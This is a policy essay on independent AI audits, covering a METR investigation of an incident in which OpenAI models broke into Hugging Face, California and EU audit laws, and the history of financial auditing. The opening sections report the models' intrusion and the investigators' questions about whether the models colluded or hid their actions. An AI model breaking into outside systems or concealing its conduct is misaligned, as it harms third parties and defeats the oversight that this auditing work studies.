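After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses more than usual about the terms they worked under.

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the models had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had worked together or hidden their actions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Both sides agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Investors, insurers and regulators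 would probably have most wanted answers on those subjects.

The investigators had planned a two-day visit, but they complained about gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. During the first two visits they worked with about 285 records of model activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set of 1,196 records, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check whether the new set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages sent by the models and tried to trace each one to a record. They concluded that the set covered the models responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Tracing a random sample back to its source is a standard audit technique, and here it gave readers a reason to trust records that the company had selected.

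The investigators also couldn't test the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. An auditor would normally want another company's tool, though perhaps nobody could have read the material in six days without AI.

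METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run the company's models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an entire AAL-1 audit would cost about that much. The middle estimate for an Illinois audit covers only staff time, and it would rise by roughly 40% if auditors had to pay the same amount for computing.

OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report, except for the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except what the report noted. The report contains detailed answers to the seven questions but no assessment of OpenAI's conduct against any standard.

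The investigators also admitted that concern about their future access affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They stood by their conclusions, but any evaluator who needs an invitation faces the same pressure, and few are so candid about it.

Both engagements went well beyond ordinary testing, but neither was an audit. The Anthropic assessment came close to AAL-2 in its length and access, but it covered one subject rather than the company's safety practices as a whole. At OpenAI, the investigators had extensive access to records of a single incident but no mandate to say whether the company had handled it well.

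### Government testing by agreement

Governments also test models by invitation. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, have examined models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that both found safety problems that developers then fixed. Government testers have sometimes had better access than private ones, including access to models' reasoning and to internal documents.

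In June 2026 a White House order invited developers to give the federal government access to their models before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, so a developer that declines can still release its model. The order could help officials learn about dangerous capabilities early, and it may get companies used to sharing models with the government. But testing an unreleased model doesn't establish whether the company keeps its safety promises, so even a developer that cooperates fully has not been audited.

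Companies including Anthropic have since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledge to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company could therefore keep the pledge without being audited, by hiring a laboratory to test one model.

### How many evaluators could do the work

METR appears to be the group most ready to carry out legally required audits. By its own account, it has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026, which METR plans to spend on research, risk assessments and investigations of incidents. METR does not mention legally required compliance audits among these plans, and it may not want to become developers' statutory auditor because it accepts no payment from them.

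The demand for staff could also exceed METR's capacity. Assuming a 40-hour week, its assessment of Anthropic took about 1,100 hours, less than half the time allowed for a medium audit in Illinois. An Illinois auditor would have to cover a framework with ten required topics. If the six people now based at Anthropic did nothing else, they could complete four medium audits a year, but the middle estimate for Illinois is seven audits, one for each developer. If each of the seven developers wanted a resident team of six, they would need 42 people.

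Other organizations have some of the necessary skills. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with several other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host teams from several organizations to verify safety practices and report incidents. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to bring in specialists in subjects such as security and biology, so no single firm needs to employ every kind of expert.

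Someone still has to lead the audit and sign the result. Accounting firms have experience of that and could hire or borrow technical staff, as the Illinois act allows. Evaluators like METR know the technology but don't sign opinions on legal compliance. Brundage and colleagues would reserve AAL-2 work for accredited organizations, but in January they were still recommending that the field create an accreditation programme. The public record doesn't support an exact count, but it is prudent to assume that only a handful of organizations could lead a serious audit today, most of them with outside help.

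When there are few auditors, one firm may audit several competitors, and each may worry that its secrets will reach the others. Auditors also become targets for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public-facing systems in the other. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but an auditor with access to unreleased models would be a more tempting target.

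### What a law can change

Some of these gaps exist because developers set the terms of evaluation, which legislators can change. A law could have required the OpenAI investigators to examine the company's safeguards and repairs. A law could also give auditors access to staff and systems without an invitation from the developer, as the FRONTIER Act would.

Publication is harder, because some information should stay secret. Anthropic had a plausible reason for its redactions, since a detailed account of how it speeds up research could help competitors do the same. That is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep it confidential. The FRONTIER Act would give officials the full version of any document a developer redacted, so they could check whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

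Developers might cooperate less if audits were legally required. OpenAI brought the investigators back twice and raised its limits on how fast they could process data, neither of which the original agreement required. A company that sees its auditor as an opponent may respond slowly and provide only what each request strictly requires. Legislators might therefore want to leave room for voluntary investigations alongside the required audits.

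A law requiring audits would not by itcreate good methods for conducting them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, writes in a personal capacity and worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Cotra points out that developers don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers publish results from alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as intended, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

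A legislature could choose a formula for measuring AI acceleration and require every auditor to use it. Auditors would then agree more often, but they might all be wrong, and developers would have a reason to look good on that formula. Cotra argues that researchers need to see the evidence about risk to develop better standards. If she is right, heavy redaction does lasting damage, because it keeps other researchers from finding mistakes in a method and improving it.

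Compliance audits depend much less on new methods, and METR's tracing of random messages shows that evaluators can adapt existing auditing techniques to AI.

A legislature also can't directly supply skilled evaluators, although a mandate can create paid work for them and public money can help train them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Access has improved fastest, largely because a few developers chose to grant it. Expertise takes longer to build. Someone who joins an evaluation team this winter will have about a year of experience when the Illinois audit requirement takes effect in January 2028.

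## Legal tools that turn a voluntary check into an expected or required one

A legislature can give audits legal weight without requiring any company to get one. For example, it can let an audited company show its report to a jury, or tell state agencies to buy only from audited companies. In principle, lawmakers could start with mild measures while auditors are scarce and add stronger ones as the profession grows.

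The main tools, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

| Tool | What the law does | What a company without an audit risks |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in court | Lets a jury consider that an audit took place | A slightly weaker defence |
| Safe harbour | Shields companies that meet a stated condition, such as passing an audit | Full exposure to lawsuits or penalties |
| Procurement condition | Stops public bodies from buying unaudited products | Lost public contracts |
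| Presumption of conformity | Treats a company that follows a named standard as meeting a legal duty | Having to prove compliance in another way |
| Standard written into law | Makes the contents of a private standard binding | A penalty, if the standard requires an audit |
| Licensing of auditors | Stops unlicensed people from selling audits | Nothing |
| Direct duty | Orders companies to have an audit | A penalty |

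The order is only rough. Licensing puts no pressure on AI companies, although it can make a later duty easier to enforce. A generous safe harbour may matter more to a company than one small public contract.

Rules of evidence and safe harbours matter only when somebody brings a case. In an ordinary negligence case, the person harmed must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and the jury weighs an audit along with the other evidence. A safe harbour gives the company a more definite benefit. If it is an affirmative defence, the company defeats the claim by proving that it met the safe harbour's condition. If it creates a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the company took reasonable care until the other side produces evidence that it didn't.

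A presumption of conformity applies to an existing legal duty. For example, if a law requires AI systems to be "appropriately" accurate, a company that follows a recognized accuracy standard doesn't have to argue about what "appropriately" means. A competitor may ignore the standard, but must then show that its own method satisfies the law.

Writing a standard into law makes compliance mandatory. Nevada's law on payment cards requires businesses to follow the current version of the card industry's security standard, so the industry can change businesses' legal duties by revising the standard. A legislature that names a fixed edition keeps control of the law's contents but may soon be enforcing an outdated text, which is a serious drawback for AI. Nevada combines its requirement with a second tool by protecting businesses that follow the standard from liability for damages after a data breach,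 unless they were grossly negligent or acted intentionally.

### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Successive versions of the bill on CalMatters show that legislators replaced it with a plan for certifying AI, then weakened the legal benefit of certification.

In the first AI version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, so a developer whose product was certified at the time of the accident could have defeated a claim even if the victim had good evidence of carelessness.

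Legislators soon changed the defence to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care. The victim could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". This would have protected developers less than it seems, because a victim suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. If any credible evidence could overcome the presumption, certification would mainly have helped against victims with almost no evidence.

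By early 2026 the proposal no longer included the presumption, so a certificate would not have brought any protection in court. A new state commission would have designated the certifiers, now called IVOs. Each IVO would still have proposed a definition of acceptable risk, monitored products after certifying them and withdrawn certificates from companies that failed to fix problems. The commission would also have recommended rules for state purchases of AI, which might have given companies a different reason to seek a certificate.

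In the June version, the commission would have written standards for auditors in two tiers, one for minimum legal compliance and one for companies that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that it was unclear whether these would be advice or "de facto regulatory benchmarks", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In July the committee proposed a new clause under which a company's audit under one of the commission's published standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a legal claim that its AI had caused harm.

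The August amendments removed the commission and both tiers of standards. Under the enacted law, California's Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs and has until 1 January 2028 to develop the application rules and criteria. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework". An applicant must explain its qualifications and methods, but it no longer has to define acceptable risk or monitor the products it assesses.

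The state will also learn less from the scheme than legislators had planned. Earlier versions of the bill required each IVO to report the combined results of its assessments and whether companies had made the repairs it prescribed. The enacted law instead requires an annual report on the IVO's own methods, funding and independence. Those reports will give legislators little evidence for deciding later whether verification works well enough to make it compulsory.

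The clause on lawsuits remains, but removing the commission made it unclear. It now applies to audits under a standard "identified" under the law, instead of one "published" by the commission. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs, but nobody has to publish a list of identified standards. Working groups will advise on "the identification of standards", and the agency must "identify and consider" existing standards when it sets its criteria. A court might accept either as identification, so a company can't be sure in advance that its audit will qualify.

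The clause also refers to "an audit" without requiring an IVO to perform it. A company could apparently hire a cheaper auditor who follows the same standard and get the same statutory benefit. A jury may give more weight to a report from a state-designated body, but the law doesn't require it to.

### A lawsuit with and without an audit

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) argued that the clause could undermine the promise that audits are voluntary by creating "substantial practical pressure for companies to obtain audits defensively". It asked legislators to add that the lack of an audit could not by itself prove negligence, but they did not. The enacted law prevents liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard", so a plaintiff can still mention the missing audit alongside other evidence.

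Suppose a company sells an AI system that manages large batteries in office buildings. The system keeps charging a faulty battery, and the resulting fire destroys a neighbour's workshop. The neighbour sues the company for $4 million.

If the company had an audit under an identified standard eight months earlier, its lawyer can tell the jury about it. The neighbour's lawyer can reply that the auditor never looked at the charging function or that the company has since updated the software. California courts might well have admitted this evidence without SB 813, because evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to prove or disprove a disputed fact, so the clause mostly saves the company an argument about relevance. Connecticut's pilot gives verified companies a similar benefit.

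The audit could also help the neighbour. From 2029, California's AB 1405 will require reports on certain audits to include the deficiencies found and the limits of the work, and will require auditors to keep the reports for at least ten years. If the auditor had warned about the charging function in the report and the company had done nothing, the neighbour could use the report to show that the company knew of the danger. A company that expects bad findings may therefore be safer in court without an audit.

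If the company never had an audit, the neighbour can argue that a careful developer would have got one. That argument is weak while few developers get audits, but it becomes stronger as audits spread, because juries can consider an industry's customs when they decide what reasonable care requires. BSA's fear could therefore come true gradually, with the first companies buying audits for protection and later ones buying them because audits have become customary. This could also happen without SB 813 if customers or insurers made audits common.

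The pressure on the company to get an audit depends on how much money the audit would save it. The table below compares the versions of the bill, using invented chances of losing the lawsuit. It ignores legal fees and settlements and assumes an audit costs $960,000, the middle estimate for an Illinois audit.

| Legal effect of the audit | Chance of losing | Expected loss per lawsuit | Saving from the audit | Lawsuits a year needed to cover its price |
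|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 50% | $2 million | – | – |
| Evidence only, as enacted | 45% | $1.8 million | $0.2 million | 4.8 |
| Rebuttable presumption | 40% | $1.6 million | $0.4 million | 2.4 |
| Affirmative defence | 5% | $0.2 million | $1.8 million | 0.5 |

On these numbers, a company would need to expect about five such lawsuits a year before an audit was worth buying for its value as evidence. A chatbot developer with hundreds of millions of users might expect that many, but a firm that sells design software probably wouldn't. BSA is right that companies face pressure to get audits, but for most companies that pressure falls well short of a de facto requirement.

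The calculation changes if audits are cheap. A $100,000 audit with the same effect would pay for itself if the company faced one lawsuit every two years. SB 813 treats shallow and deep audits the same as long as both follow an identified standard, so companies that want legal protection have a reason to look for the least demanding standard.

### Colorado's repealed safe harbour

Colorado tied its safe harbour to a voluntary framework instead of an audit. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies that build or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs and loans. Only the attorney general could have enforced it. A company that broke the act would have had a defence if it had found and fixed the problem itself and was otherwise following NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework or a comparable guide.

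NIST's framework has no pass mark, so a company would have had to persuade the attorney general or a court that it had followed the advice. An outside assessment might have helped, so the safe harbour could have created some demand for assurance even though the act didn't require an assessment.

Colorado legislators repealed the safe harbour in May 2026 through SB 26-189, weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect on 30 June, so it was never tested. Companies that had adopted the NIST framework for protection in Colorado lost that reason to keep using it, and no court had ruled on what counted as following it. Texas still has a similar defence in its own AI law. But a safe harbour is only as useful to a company as the liability it removes, so an assurance firm that builds its business around one can lose its customers when a legislature relaxes the underlying duty.

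### Making audits a condition of public contracts

Governments can impose conditions on companies that sell to them without regulating the whole industry. StateScoop reports that California now requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. A rule like this makes companies describe their safeguards, but it becomes an audit condition only if the state also asks someone outside the company to check the description.

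The Pentagon has gone through both stages with cybersecurity. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold certain sensitive information have had to follow a NIST standard with 110 requirements. Most vouched for their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not applying the requirements consistently. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a programme that will require many of them to get a certificate from an accredited outside assessor.

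This is a good example of a voluntary declaration becoming a required audit, but the change took eight years and depended on a buyer whose business many of the companies needed. The requirements hardly changed in that time, so assessors could learn them before certification became compulsory. A state government has much less power over a frontier developer than that buyer had over those companies.

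Procurement rules also tend to cover only the product being sold, so they would not cover an internal prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. To cover such models, a government would have to require an audit of the whole company as a condition of its contracts.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act already requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most of these systems don't need outside certification, though news articles and compliance guides often say or imply that they do.

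The EU AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to draft these standards, then lists the ones it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself give a company this presumption of conformity, because ISO wrote the standard for general use, not to match the act.

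Article 43 determines who checks whether a system complies. For hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses on the act's main high-risk list, the company that makes the system checks it. The company compares its quality management system and technical documents with the act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Authorities can investigate later and impose fines, but no outsider has to approve the product before it goes on sale.

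Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the main exception on that list. Their makers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national government. Good standards can therefore lead to fewer outside checks, while supporters of a voluntary market in Britain and America hope they will lead to more.

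AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts follows the existing procedure for the product. That procedure sometimes involves a notified body, but the requirement then comes from older product law as well as the AI Act.

Article 43, as adopted in 2024, also lets the European Commission extend outside assessment by notified bodies to the other uses on the high-risk list without new legislation. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Few laws come closer to a gradual move from voluntary to required audits, since officials would wait for evidence and a supply of assessors.

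That evidence will take time to arrive. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the main high-risk list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission can hardly judge how well self-assessment works before companies have to do it, so an extension before 2029 seems unlikely.

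Late standards were a major reason for the delay, even though the EU had fixed its deadlines in advance, which should have encouraged everyone involved to finish on time. Setting a start date in a statute therefore doesn't guarantee that the standards it depends on will be ready. Illinois faces less risk of such a delay because its auditors will use the developer's own framework as their criteria.

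### Outside evaluators in the EU's code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and reduce risks that could affect the whole EU. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers can use to show they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

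Companies that signed the code's safety chapter agreed to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to doing their own testing. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it can show that the new model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the code's process, or if it searches early enough, for example through a public call, and finds no one suitable.

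The second exception depends on the supply of assessors, as does the start date for adequacy assessments in the FRONTIER Act. Under that federal bill, a government official would decide whether a suitable assessor exists, but the code leaves the search to the developer. A company that didn't want outside assessors could set demanding qualifications and report that nobody met them. The European Commission could challenge that, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the EU AI Act.

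The code makes outside evaluation an expected practice for developers that sign it, which is more than California's SB 813 does. It still does not require an audit, because the evaluators only have to test models.

### AB 1405 and the supply of auditors

Under AB 1405, the Government Operations Agency must open its register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". According to CalMatters, this means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI product needs to comply with state law. The definition probably covers an audit of whether a developer had followed its safety framework, as California's SB 53 requires. Many of today's evaluators could keep working without registering, because it probably doesn't cover laboratory tests of how much information a model can give about biological weapons.

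Under AB 1405, an auditor registers by paying an annual fee and submitting information such as its accreditations, a description of its services and the standards it applies. It doesn't have to pass an exam or show a minimum amount of experience. AB 1405 is therefore weaker than a licensing law such as the one for accountants, although it makes registration compulsory and lets the agency add professional standards later.

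The rules on independence are more demanding. Auditors can't evaluate controls that they designed or operated for the client. They can't assign anyone to the audit who, during the previous 12 months, had an important role in its subject as an employee of the client. Individual auditors can't seek a job with the client while they are working on the audit. An earlier version of the rules also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that restriction, so an auditor could now apply to the client soon after signing a favourable report.

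Under AB 1405, anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards count as meeting the independence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accounting firms can therefore enter the market without adopting a second set of ethical rules, which gives them an advantage over specialist AI firms.

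Auditors also have to follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This writes standards into law loosely, so auditors can start work before the standards are ready but will have to use better ones later. Until then, two registered firms could audit the same company using quite different methods.

AB 1405 does not require any company to hire these firms. If no company wanted a covered audit, the register could legally stay empty.

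### A direct duty for companion chatbots

California does require audits under a different law, SB 1119, which covers chatbots that can act as companions. Governor Newsom signed it the day after he signed AB 1405 and SB 813. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that lets children use such a chatbot must have an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if that is later, and another every two years after that. It also needs an audit before releasing a major change if its own risk assessment shows that the change makes the chatbot more dangerous for children. Companies with revenue below $500 million in the preceding year are exempt until 2032.

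Many of the criteria are concrete. For example, a child's session is limited to one hour by default, and only a parent may change that limit. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child. An auditor can check the time limit in a few minutes, but assessing whether the measures are reasonable takes testing and some judgement. Unlike in Illinois, legislators wrote these criteria themselves.

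The penalties could also be much larger than in Illinois. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If a court decided that a missed audit had affected 100,000 children, the maximum for negligence would be $500 million. Few large companies would want to risk a penalty of that size, though it isn't clear whether a court would count every child who used an unaudited chatbot as "affected".

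SB 1119 relies on AB 1405 for most of its rules about auditors. Legislators wrote a backup version of the audit section, with its own rules on auditors' competence and independence, in case AB 1405 failed. The version that now applies leaves those rules out.

This avoids duplication but may create a gap. The first audits are due by the day registration becomes compulsory, so companies will have to arrange many of them in 2028. Unless the agency opens the register early, the auditors who do this work won't be registered or bound by AB 1405's detailed rules. SB 1119 still calls for an "independent third-party auditor", but its operative version doesn't define "independent". The agency could largely solve the problem by opening the register in early 2028, since 1 January 2029 is only the deadline for opening it.

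### Whether California moved by degrees

California's record offers some evidence that regulating auditors first makes a later audit mandate easier to pass. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed earlier bills that had contained audit requirements. Legislators had removed the requirements from SB 53, two chatbot bills and a bill on health-care AI, which the committee blamed on the lack of a framework for auditors. About two months later, California had enacted a register of auditors and an audit requirement that depended on it.

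The two laws passed together, however, so legislators had no experience with registered auditors when they voted for the mandate. They had also written a version of SB 1119 that would have required audits even if AB 1405 had failed, which suggests they didn't consider the register essential. Concern about children probably did more to get the requirement passed than confidence in the auditing profession.

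Opposition still affected the details. An earlier version of the chatbot bill would have required annual audits and had the attorney general set professional standards for auditors. The enacted law allows two years between most audits and leaves the regulation of auditors to AB 1405. The attorney general can request the full report only "for cause", and the company may redact trade secrets and private information first.

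SB 813, by contrast, was weakened over the same period. It started with a complete defence against some lawsuits and ended with only a sentence about relevance, and its IVOs lost the power to certify anything. Legislators therefore strengthened audits for one product while weakening the incentives to audit AI in general. Frontier developers in California still do not have to hire an auditor unless they also run a chatbot covered by the children's law.

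## What financial auditing shows about whether law or the market came first

Both sides of the argument over AI audits cite the history of company accounts. Supporters of a mandate point out that the law requires listed companies to have audits, while those who would rather wait reply that most listed companies were already paying for audits before the law required them. Both statements are true, but Britain and the United States reached compulsory audits by different routes.

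### Britain required audits, dropped the requirement and restored it

In 1844 Parliament let founders create a company by registering it, instead of obtaining a royal charter or a private act of Parliament. A committee chaired by William Gladstone worried about fraud, so the new law also required each company to appoint auditors. Shareholders chose at least one of them, and the Board of Trade, a government department, could appoint one if they didn't. Auditors could inspect the books at any reasonable time, and their report went to a public registrar.

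The law therefore created a duty, a right of access and a public result, but few people were qualified to do the work. *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a history written for a British inquiry into the audit market, calls the audit clauses ineffective because a shareholder vote didn't make an auditor competent or independent. Many auditors were simply shareholders. England's chartered accountants had no institute until 1880.

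Parliament made audits optional in 1856 by moving the audit clauses into a set of model rules that companies could adopt, change or ignore. Many companies, perhaps most, left the clauses out. The optional clauses were better than the earlier compulsory ones. Auditors had to say whether the balance sheet was "full and fair", and they could hire accountants at the company's expense.

Professional auditing spread while audits were voluntary. *The Problematical Nature of Auditor Independence* (Edwards and West, 2021) reports that in 1886, 725 of the 943 listed British companies with known auditors (77%) used professionally qualified accountants. Anderson and Edwards, who studied that year's audit arrangements, concluded that the professionals had become dominant by then and possibly earlier. The percentage excludes companies whose auditors are unknown, so it isn't the share of all companies that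 had an audit.

Voluntary audits didn't prevent large frauds. The City of Glasgow Bank, which collapsed in 1878, had hidden huge losses behind false balance sheets. In 1900 Parliament again required most companies, though not banks, to have audits, on terms close to the old model rules. Auditors did not need a recognized qualification or special experience until the Companies Act of 1947.

Britain is a precedent for a voluntary rule becoming law, though the change took 44 years. The failure of the 1844 act supports the worry that an early mandate may produce worthless audits. But Parliament could have set standards for auditors in 1844 and did not try, so the failure doesn't show that a mandate must wait for a mature profession.

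The voluntary audits also had a weakness that the adoption figures don't show. Edwards and West identified 69 Victorian companies that bought a "continuous audit", in which an accountant checked the books throughout the year. Directors often used it to catch careless or dishonest employees, although shareholders thought the auditor was there to watch the directors. The work paid well, with one bank paying £300 for it in 1883, when the average worker earned less than £50 a year. An AI developer that chooses its own audit may likewise buy help with problems its managers want to solve and leave the managers' own decisions unexamined.

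### How many American companies had audits before 1933

American companies had no general federal duty to have an audit until the 1930s. The best-known estimates of voluntary auditing are usually credited to the economist George Benston, who estimated that 82% of New York Stock Exchange companies had an audit in 1926 and 94% in 1934. Edwards and West give the same percentages but take them from a 1980 work by Wallace. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021), a later and much larger study, notes that Benston counted 333 companies for 1926 and 508 for 1934.

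| Companies | Year | Share with an audit |
|---|---|---|
| US public companies (Bourveau and colleagues) | 1900 | Under 30% |
| New York Stock Exchange (Benston) | 1926 | 82% |
| New York Stock Exchange (Senate testimony) | 1933 | 85% |
| US public companies (Bourveau and colleagues) | 1933 | About 80% |
| New York Stock Exchange (Benston) | 1934 | 94% |

The 1926 figure is better evidence of voluntary demand than the 1934 one. From April 1932 the exchange asked companies applying for a listing to promise annual audits, and in 1933 Congress passed the first Securities Act, so some of the companies in the 94% were responding to a private rule or a new law. Companies that wanted access to the exchange's investors had to accept its terms, and large customers later used the same kind of power to spread SOC 2 reports.

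Bourveau and colleagues searched the annual reports of 1,528 companies for auditors' statements. They estimate that the federal mandate raised the share of companies with audits by at most eight percentage points. When they compared companies under the mandate with others outside it, such as those traded off the exchanges, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Their sample probably overstates slightly how common voluntary audits were, because it excludes companies that published no annual report.

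In the United States, the practice clearly came before the law, but the share of companies with an auditor took about 33 years to rise from under 30% to 80%.

### What the Securities Acts added

The Securities Act of 1933 required companies offering new securities to the public to provide audited accounts. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it require audited annual reports from companies traded on exchanges. The SEC did so within months.

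The laws covered a wide range of companies, but not all. The compromise behind them left out banks, railways and many others, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Railways already had federal inspectors. Most companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges were not covered until 1964.

The change in liability was sharper. Before 1933, an investor who had no contract with an auditor could generally sue the auditor only for fraud or gross negligence. The 1933 act let investors sue for ordinary negligence if they had bought new securities on the basis of a false audited statement. Regulators could also stop a company from selling securities if its filing was incomplete or misleading, so a bad audit could now block the client's access to investors. Illinois's attorney general can fine an AI developer after a bad audit, but SB 315 gives the attorney general no comparable power to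 stop the developer from releasing a model.

The acts called for "independent" accountants and left regulators to define the term. The SEC could also have written auditing standards, but at first it mostly let accountants write their own. It took more interest after the McKesson & Robbins scandal of 1938, in which a drug company had invented much of its stock and many of the debts it was supposedly owed. Congress had made audits compulsory five years earlier, but *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978) explains that the profession only recommended inspecting stock and writing to debtors, and did not require either.

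Auditors were also promising less. Bourveau and colleagues found that auditors' statements grew about 50% longer around 1934, but auditors moved away from vouching for a company's financial position and increasingly gave an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted accounting rules. The New York Stock Exchange and the accountants' institute drove much of this change, which began before the SEC existed. In AI terms, auditors moved from something like an adequacy assessment towards a compliance audit. This made their work more consistent and reduced what investors could blame them for.

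Evidence on whether the laws helped investors is mixed. Bourveau and colleagues found no significant gain in market value or ease of trading for companies that the 1934 mandate forced to get audits, compared with companies that already had them. However, the mandate forced few companies to get audits, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. In *Does Securities Regulation Matter?*, Zhao, Li and Xu grouped New York-listed companies by how much they had disclosed before 1934. Share prices became steadier after the act, especially among companies that had disclosed less.

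Congress extended the rules to larger companies traded outside the exchanges in 1964. An article published by the Cato Institute estimates that shares in companies newly subject to all the requirements returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than those of similar exchange-listed companies while the change was under way. This effect is large, but it can't be attributed to the audits alone because the companies had to make several kinds of disclosure at once.

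### Why Congress chose private auditors

Early plans for the 1933 act would have used government auditors. Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, helped persuade the Senate banking committee to use private ones instead. He told the senators that 85% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had independent audits and that the country had about 15,000 certified public accountants. Senator Alben Barkley asked him who audited the accountants, and Carter replied that their conscience did.

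Wiesen's reading of the record suggests that the committee did not carefully weigh the case for private auditing, although people sometimes cite the outcome of this famous exchange as a considered judgement in its favour. Committee members had to hear the 85% figure twice, and the chairman hurried Carter along just as he was getting to practical proposals. When asked how far accountants looked beyond a company's books, Robert Healy, a government lawyer who would help administer the act, said it was hard to answer because "I do not know what they do."

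Carter had a strong practical argument, because the private profession already had thousands of trained people and a government service would have had to recruit its own. Legislators writing AI law don't face the same choice. Only a handful of organizations can lead a serious audit of a frontier developer, so either a public inspectorate or a private profession would have to train most of its staff.

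### Enron and the end of self-regulation

For decades after 1933, American accountants largely regulated themselves. Their professional institute wrote the auditing standards, and large firms reviewed each other's work.

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using off-the-books partnerships to hide debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen risked losing both if it angered Enron's managers. Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents as the company was coming under investigation. Around the same time, Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report under the accounting profession's own review scheme.

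A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but little of the firm remained. By then, WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, had admitted to billions of dollars in false accounting.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required the partners in charge of an audit to be replaced after five years. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor instead of the managers, although the company still pays.

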